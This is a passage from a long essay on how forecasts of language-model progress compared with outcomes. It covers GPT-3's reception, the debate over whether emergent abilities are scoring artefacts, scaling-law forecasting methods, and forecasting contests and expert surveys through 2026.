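Christiano could point to his decision to leave theoretical work and stake years of his career on practical machine learning. He had long expected powerful systems to learn mainly by imitating people, and had been interested in language models for that reason. He also had unusually good information, since Kaplan and colleagues thank him for discussing their work and commenting on drafts. None of this is a dated forecast of GPT-3, and he didn't claim that it was.

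Christiano's strongest reply was about how to score the disagreement. Someone who thinks startling events are rare will nearly always make forecasts that sound boring, and if an opponent who thinks they are common never gives a number, every startling event will look like a win for the opponent. Christiano suggested putting probabilities on a batch of events. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five independent developments a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives each 5 percent. If none happens, the evidence favours Christiano by (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4 to 1, and if exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Neither result would settle the matter, but over many such batches an outsider could learn whose expectations to trust.

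Yudkowsky replied that the events he cared about were milestones, such as a model becoming useful without any retraining, which are hard to define until they have happened. That is a fair point, and it explains why neither man could produce a record of predictions about GPT-3. It also leaves little evidence for his own view. "It might stay on trend or it might break" was compatible with GPT-3 and would have been just as compatible with a failure. A person who gave both outcomes even odds would have had a surprisal of 1 bit whichever happened. The two eventually found a disagreement they could put numbers on, about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

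### Four things that could have been surprising

Much of the argument made no progress because the participants had different events in mind. At least four things happened in May 2020, and the question of whether they were unexpected needs a separate answer for each.

The loss trend held. Anyone who had read Kaplan and colleagues should have thought this the most likely outcome, though their estimate of where the trend would break gave some reason for doubt. It was unexpected for people who had dismissed scaling, and Bisk and colleagues had published reasons for doubt only a month before. Barnett is right that someone could have foreseen this part, but many people did not, as Branwen says.

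It was a little surprising that someone had paid for a model as large as GPT-3 by the spring of 2020, though it was reasonable to expect one by 2021. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to Turing-NLG a year later, the record model size grew about elevenfold. Three more months at that pace would have given a model of about 31 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly six times larger, which put it eight or nine months ahead of the trend. That is a short lead, and the commenter of March 2019 had allowed for a model of this size. But the financial commitment was larger than the parameter count suggests. Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and they could not afford to train the model again. A participant at the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared such projects to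 particle accelerators.

With GPT-3, few-shot learning became good enough to compete with fine-tuning on some tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes the behaviour as mostly absent in GPT-2. That is somewhat too strong, because GPT-2 had shown traces of it, and OpenAI had reported that its scores without fine-tuning rose with model size. A forecaster could therefore have expected improvement. Predicting that GPT-3 would beat fine-tuned systems at trivia, or get every two-digit sum right while doing no better than chance on WiC, would have taken much more confidence, and there is no record of anyone doing so. Nor could anyone have derived these results from theory, since nobody yet knew which circuits let a model learn from its prompt. Even after seeing the results, Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its examples or recognising tasks from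 its training.

People found GPT-3 useful, and this was the least well predicted part of the step from GPT-2. Nostalgebraist had access to the whole paper and years of relevant experience, but still expected few-shot learning to have little practical value. By the time of the 2021 argument, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3. One participant pointed out that a graph of revenue from such models would stay at zero for years and then suddenly rise, and that Penn Treebank scores could have predicted the date of that rise only if someone had known in advance what score a saleable product needed. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some, which is true but doesn't help anyone predict when it will happen.

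In the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues were cautious about how useful the model would be. They called models of this size expensive and inconvenient to run, and thought that training a model only to predict text would probably run into limits. As remedies, they suggested learning goals from human judgements, further training by reinforcement learning, and adding images. OpenAI used the first two to make ChatGPT two and a half years later. Their suggestions were a rather good forecast of how such models would reach the public, though they gave no date or probability.

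## Are abilities that appear suddenly also unpredictable?

As language models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve, but some abilities, such as addition in GPT-3, seem to appear between one model size and the next. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can forecast a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities.

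They gave two other examples besides addition. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. A family of Google models that write programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6 percent of their test problems at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion.

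Neither example is strong evidence of a sudden change. The largest Gopher model was more than forty times the size of the models that scored near chance, and the ability could have grown steadily across that gap. In the programming example, the score roughly doubled when the size doubled. A score proportional to size would look much the same, with 0.06 percent at 0.68 billion parameters, 0.6 percent at 6.8 billion and 6 percent at 68 billion.

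Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of unpredictability unrelated to sudden jumps. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues tried models similar to GPT-3 as recommendation systems, a job usually done by specialised programs. To their surprise, larger models were better at it.

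### A definition with two parts

Most of the later argument is about the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. According to the paper, nobody can therefore predict the ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near chance and then rises.

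An ability that appears suddenly in test scores can't be predicted by extrapolating from the flat scores that came before it, but it may be predictable from a better measurement. Someone who heats a pan of water and records only whether it is boiling will write "no" at 20, 50 and 90 degrees, and could not extrapolate from those answers to what happens at 100. Someone with a thermometer and a physics textbook could predict that the water will boil.

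The flat part of a graph is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether larger models would eventually do better. In 2020, GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, the test of word senses. OpenAI suggested that the design or the training method might be at fault, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, and performance on WiC rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

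Wei and colleagues listed more than twenty such abilities, which appeared at very different model sizes. Writing out the working helped fine-tuned models do eight-digit addition starting at only 40 million parameters. On word problems, asking for intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. These thresholds can change with how a model is trained. DeepMind's Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, after training on more data with about the same computing power.

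### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that it counts as correct only if every token is right, and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

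chance of a correct answer = p^10

Consider three models of increasing size:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

The first model gets half the tokens right, but it has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who looks only at whole answers would conclude that it has no ability. The second model then seems to have acquired the ability suddenly, although its accuracy per token is less than double the first model's.

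Accuracy per token can come from a smooth scaling law. If the loss on a token is measured in nats, the accuracy is p = e^(−loss), so these three models have losses of 0.69, 0.11 and 0.02. Multiple-choice tests can also create a jump. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, scores jumped when the researchers marked whole answers right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each of the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers.

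Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many reported emergent abilities. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, at most 5 produced any sign of emergence. More than 92 percent of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand as emergent appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer.

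"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also produced jumps where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When performance was instead measured by the number of photographs with error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with networks that classify handwritten characters when an answer counted as correct only if several characters in a row were right.

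This is good evidence that a scoring rule can produce a jump, and did in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was predictable, because almost any four rising points will look smooth. The underlying improvement can also be large. If each answer to a three-digit addition had three digits, and GPT-3 got each one right or wrong independently, its rise from 8 to 80 percent accuracy would require accuracy per digit to rise from 43 to 93 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can never have them.

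Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that scoring by exact match might hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance.

### Is partial credit worth anything?

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. If you ask ChatGPT for 15 + 23, you want 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is not useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. The same is true of a program that fails because of one wrong character.

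This is a good defence of calling the jumps important, but it does not show that they are unpredictable. Wei wrote that a smoothly improving score would matter a great deal if researchers could use it to forecast the exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, was quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Li said Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the mirage paper, told the magazine that the transition was much more predictable than people thought.

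The arithmetic shows why both could be right. In the example above, someone who correctly forecasts an accuracy of 0.90 per token can forecast a score of 35 percent. But if the forecaster can say only that accuracy will be between 0.88 and 0.92, the score could be from 28 to 43 percent. Small errors in forecasting accuracy matter more when answers are longer. With a hundred tokens, raising accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 per token raises the score from 13 to 37 percent.

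Some jumps also remain when scoring gives partial credit. Wei's example was transliterating English from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink and several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability the models gave to the right answer. The scores still stayed flat and then rose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

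The choice of score explains many jumps, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears when researchers change the score, change the prompt, or separate easy questions from hard ones. It also recommends checking whether anything has changed inside the model.

### How far ahead can anyone predict an ability?

OpenAI made the best-known attempt while it was training GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers forecast the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They also registered forecasts for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth. They avoided the flat line by letting each small model attempt a problem many times, so that even a very low success rate would show up. Then they fitted the curve

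average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is computing power and α and k are positive constants. They had divided the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Four others did almost as well, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

OpenAI recorded its forecast of this ability before the model was finished, which researchers rarely do, and counted only programs that worked. The forecast therefore partly answers Wei's complaint. But the method works only on problems that small models sometimes solve, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. The method could not have forecast an ability that small models lacked entirely.

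Snell and colleagues worked on that harder problem. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and that more fine-tuning examples make it appear earlier still. They took models that scored near chance with a few examples in the prompt, fine-tuned them on different amounts of data, and described each set of results with the formula

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

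Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. They worked out how E changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated that trend down to the few examples in a prompt.

Using only models with 3 billion parameters, Snell and colleagues forecast the point at which ability appears on four benchmarks to within 0.1 nats, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. Ability appeared on MMLU at 4.3 times the computing power the forecast needed, on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) at 3.9 times, on judging whether sentences are grammatical at 2.3 times, and on CommonsenseQA at 1.9 times. GPT-3 used about 13 times as much computing power as the next model down in its family, which is too large a gap for this method to forecast across. An error of 0.1 nats isn't tiny either, although several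 of the forecasts came much closer. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they estimated that a fall of 0.15 nats would require going from 70 to about 325 billion parameters.

Snell and colleagues made that estimate as part of a real forecast. The largest LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted that the score would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lay between roughly 250 and 500 billion. This forecast includes everything required to call a later result surprising, including a probability, but they had no larger model trained on the same data to test it.

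Such forecasts have had mixed success in work from 2025 and 2026. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found 28 tasks that did not follow a simple curve. Depending on the task, performance fell as models grew, rose and fell, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) reported that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reported that accuracy often follows a simple curve when researchers vary only model size, but frequently departs from it when models come from different developers with different methods.

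Forecasts also become less reliable when they extrapolate from much smaller models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to forecast how often Pythia-12B, an open model, would solve problems on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful when based on models trained with at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's computing power, but became unreliable below that.

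Loss is a more dependable guide to abilities that some model already has. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Once one model has learned to do something, a developer can therefore estimate when the next one will. This doesn't help predict an ability that no model has shown yet.

The most successful attempt so far is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made hard benchmarks easier by giving models part of the solution. A small model that never solves a problem alone may solve it when it can see half of the working. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that extra help acts much like extra computing power. In its simplest form, their law is

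accuracy = σ(β1 × C + β2 × H + β3)

where C is the logarithm of the training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They estimated the three constants from small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of a large model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of open models. Without help, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until they were trained with about 10^22 operations, and the largest, trained with 10^23, scored 25.9 percent. A law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth as many, forecast that score to within 3 percentage points. The help for this forecast came from a second model, which had the solution in its prompt and influenced each word the small model wrote. An ordinary curve fitted to the small models' unaided scores gave a forecast that was 13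 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the gap to 12 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

| Forecast | Ratio of computing power, target to largest model used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | at least 10,000 | Very close |
| GPT-4 on HumanEval, without the 15 hardest problems (OpenAI) | at least 1,000 | Close for five of six groups |
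| Where four benchmark scores begin to rise (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 | Within 0.1 nats |
| Pythia-12B's success rate (*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*) | up to about 100 | Useful |
| Largest Delphi model on GSM8K (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 | Within 3 points |

The Delphi result is strong evidence against the "thus" in Wei's definition. The ability was absent in the small models and present in the largest, but it could still be forecast from the small models. The forecast is less impressive because the large model already existed, although its scores were not used in the fit. For their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues also chose benchmarks on which some models scored zero and others did not. This makes sense for testing the method, but it means they knew that the ability would appear eventually.

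The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions, so it can forecast only those abilities for which somebody has already written a test.

### Should "emergent" mean sudden or unforeseen at all?

Some critics think this whole argument uses the wrong definition of emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use an older meaning from their field, the study of complex systems. On their account, emergence occurs when a system becomes organised in such a way that a shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow from its pressure and density without tracking any molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt or surprising.

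An abrupt change isn't enough to show that an ability is emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer writes the last loop, and then work perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues point out that this sudden improvement doesn't make the program's ability emergent. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to look inside it and find a new, simpler representation that the model uses to do the task.

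Krakauer and colleagues' best candidate for emergence does not involve a sudden jump in ability as the network gets larger. Researchers trained a network on legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this case, because later work suggested that the network might be relying on a large collection of rules of thumb. They think the evidence for emergence in language models is incomplete.

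The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that Wei's definition is "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes how results look from outside and ignores what produces them. If people had only ever built large models, he argues, they would have no small models for comparison and could not call any ability emergent in Wei's sense, yet the abilities and their causes would be the same. He also objects to the argument about scoring rules, because changing the score does not change what a model can do. He thinks it would be unfortunate if emergence depended on how steep a line on a graph is.

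Havlík nevertheless concludes that the abilities are emergent, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of its individual neurons. This standard seems too generous, because a model's most ordinary abilities meet it as well as its most startling ones. Calling an ability emergent then no longer means that it needs a special explanation. Krakauer and colleagues have a more useful test, since a network could fail it, but applying it requires knowledge of a model's internal workings that researchers often lack.

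Both critiques are a reason to stop using "emergent" to mean "unexpected". Whether a score rose suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone forecast it. Sudden and gradual rises have each been forecast in some cases and not in others.

The clearest case of an ability that was both sudden and unpredicted comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, even though the bet turned out the other way. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it did well. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. GPT-4's result was not a complete surprise, because researchers had recently seen other declining trends reverse in larger models.

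The evidence that an ability can appear gradually and still be unpredicted is weaker, because Ganguli and colleagues reported their surprise afterwards and gave no earlier probability. In the case of the ability that appeared suddenly but was predicted, researchers made the forecast after the model existed, to test the forecasting method.

| | Predicted | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | GPT-4's loss, forecast by OpenAI from models with at most 1/10,000 of its computing power | The usefulness of models like GPT-3 as recommendation systems, which surprised Ganguli and colleagues |
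| **Sudden** | The largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K, which van Adrichem and colleagues forecast from models with at most 1/1,000 of its computing power | GPT-4's success on Hindsight Neglect, after larger models had been doing worse |

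## How did written forecasts compare with what language models went on to do?

Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest is the best record of what careful outsiders expected in the years after GPT-3. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each forecast was a probability distribution, so we can distinguish results that were slightly off from those the forecasters thought very unlikely.

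One of the benchmarks was MMLU. Another, MATH, has problems from contests for strong high-school mathematicians, which a model must answer without multiple-choice options. The other two were vision tests. In one, programs had to recognise what was happening in short videos, and in the other, they had to classify small photographs altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
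|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best scores at the time of the forecasts were 6.9 percent on MATH and 44 percent on MMLU. Forecasters expected moderate improvement on both, but scores rose much more than they expected. They overestimated progress on the altered photographs, the only test of robustness.

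The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90 percent probability range. Such a range normally leaves 5 percent on either side, so the forecasters had given scores that high less than a 5 percent chance. Each result therefore had a surprisal of more than 4.3 bits. Steinhardt published the distributions as graphs, so the surprisals can't be calculated more exactly. The surprisal for MATH was probably much higher, because according to Planned Obsolescence the forecasters thought even a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely.

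If a forecaster's 90 percent ranges are sound, each misses one time in ten, and at least two out of four independent ranges will miss about 5 percent of the time. But MATH and MMLU were not independent, since better language models would raise both scores, so it is somewhat easier to attribute the two misses to bad luck.

### How much depended on one paper?

The MATH result came from a single paper, which introduced Google's Minerva model on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7 percent, although the paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20 percent. If Google had waited two days, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic.

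The 38-point gap depends heavily on the date of the paper. The same forecasters' estimate for June 2025 is more informative. They expected 52 percent, which Minerva very nearly reached three years early, and a delay of a few days would have made no difference to this error.

The contest had other weaknesses. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that, without that limit, his range for MMLU would have included the result, but he was 90 percent sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width. They gave a score of at least 50 percent only about a one-in-four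 chance, even with four more years.

It is harder to say whether forecasters should have known better. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that researchers had tried very few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the low scores were weak evidence that the benchmark was hard. Scores on LAMBADA, a benchmark on which GPT-3 later did well, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its introduction. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80 percent on MATH more than a 5 percent chance, but admitted to judging this in hindsight.

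*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* had given forecasters a reason for pessimism. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. The human scores may also have made the test look harder than it was. Computer science students scored between 40 and 90 percent, but they had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

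Steinhardt was more surprised than the forecasters. In 2021 he had been startled that they expected models to score more than 50 percent on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached that high. He believed most machine-learning researchers expected even less than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But hardly any researchers had written down a forecast, so the evidence that they were surprised is mostly his impression.

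In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's MMLU score, 86.4 percent, was at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him. These are only two questions, and a forecaster can get middling percentiles by making the distributions very wide. But Steinhardt had also published his reasons, and most of the improvements he had listed did occur, although he had forgotten that the next models would train on more data.

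Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for the next year was 72.5 percent, which Steinhardt publicly called too low because combining two existing models would already give 74.2 percent. When the question closed a month later, their distribution was still far below the eventual result. By Baras and Na'aman's standard, this result merits less surprise than the first, since the forecasters had been told why their number was too low.

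### What researchers told the surveys

Steinhardt's contest provides little evidence about researchers' forecasts. The best evidence comes from surveys by the research organisation AI Impacts. In 2016 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach a series of milestones. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers of 352 experts on 32 milestones and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right".

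That average combines errors in opposite directions. Planned Obsolescence reports that language and programming advanced faster than the experts had expected, while robotics and game playing advanced more slowly. The experts predicted that AI would write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. At the time of Asterisk's retrospective, AI still could not fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. A researcher could therefore have been right about the overall pace of AI progress and still been surprised by language models.

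Grace ran the survey again in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and this time the experts did worse. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached such milestones within months. Minerva had come out at about the same time as the survey, but many researchers were still unprepared for the next large jump.

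These results show how many years the typical expert was off by, but they don't give a surprisal, because a median forecast of 2026 for sorting programs is compatible with either a 30 percent or a 3 percent chance by 2021. Somebody also has to decide when AI has reached each milestone, which is easier for a sorting program than for an essay. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, and their median answer was decades too late.

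### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did record probabilities. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons and the others superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events on many subjects. They made forecasts, argued with one another and then revised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI scores that actually occurred, with surprisal calculated from them. (QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.)

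| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |

The experts were mildly surprised, and the superforecasters more so. Both groups had given a lower probability to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 than to any of these results.

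How badly the superforecasters did overall depends on how the three results are related. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts implied a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three would occur, a combined surprisal of 9.5 bits. But one good new model could raise all three scores. If the results always occurred together, their joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the three, 7.2 percent, and the surprisal as low as 3.8 bits. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 5.4 bits and 2.2 bits. Treating the results as three separate failures probably counts one mistake, about how quickly language models would improve, more than once.

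The superforecasters were wrong partly because they had not followed the news. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55 percent, although Minerva reached 50 percent at about the time their forecasts were due. They later raised their forecasts. Discussion did not always help. The experts' initial estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered them after the two groups talked. Both groups' final estimates were roughly $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, who found this baffling, expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

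The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so the tournament does not show that they underestimated technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 or $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that did not happen. On MATH, the no-change rule would have been very inaccurate.

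### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, and a group of AI enthusiasts predicted the next year's progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey that asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people.

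| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
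| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated public concern and progress on software repairs, and underestimated revenue and progress in computer security. The revenue error was partly due to the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

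The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. It did rise, which gives a surprisal of 1.7 bits. Increases in the ratings for computer security and for models acting on their own each had a surprisal of less than 1 bit.

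These forecasters had probably thought more about fast AI progress than almost anyone else, so their good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of what researchers or the public expected. The forecasts do show that someone could have foreseen most of these scores a year ahead, although the forecasters failed to foresee the money.

### An expert panel in 2025 and 2026

A more representative group made worse forecasts about a programming test. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey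 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

The experts were wrong about the score, but the advance behind it was smaller than the two percentages and the apparent five-year error suggest. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth nearly 7 points. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three.

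In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR calls the time horizon. METR finds out how long human experts need for various software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a given level, such as 80 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median forecasts for the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of the year: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

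Misses like these changed the panel's broader views only a little. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Someone can be badly wrong about one year's score and still have little reason to revise a forecast for 2040, especially if they never thought the score mattered much.

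Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

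Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts matches the results of the persuasion tournament, but it doesn't hold on every question. Superforecasters on the expert panel gave slightly higher forecasts than experts for the time horizon in 2026. They also expected models to complete eight-hour tasks at 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Todd argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most intellectual work by 2030, and he thinks his forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. It had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as equivalent to a later rise from 10 to 12. On the curve that scores tend to follow, the equivalent rise is from 10 to 20.

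### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra faced the same choice between trends. The longest 50 percent time horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth looked faster, she set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

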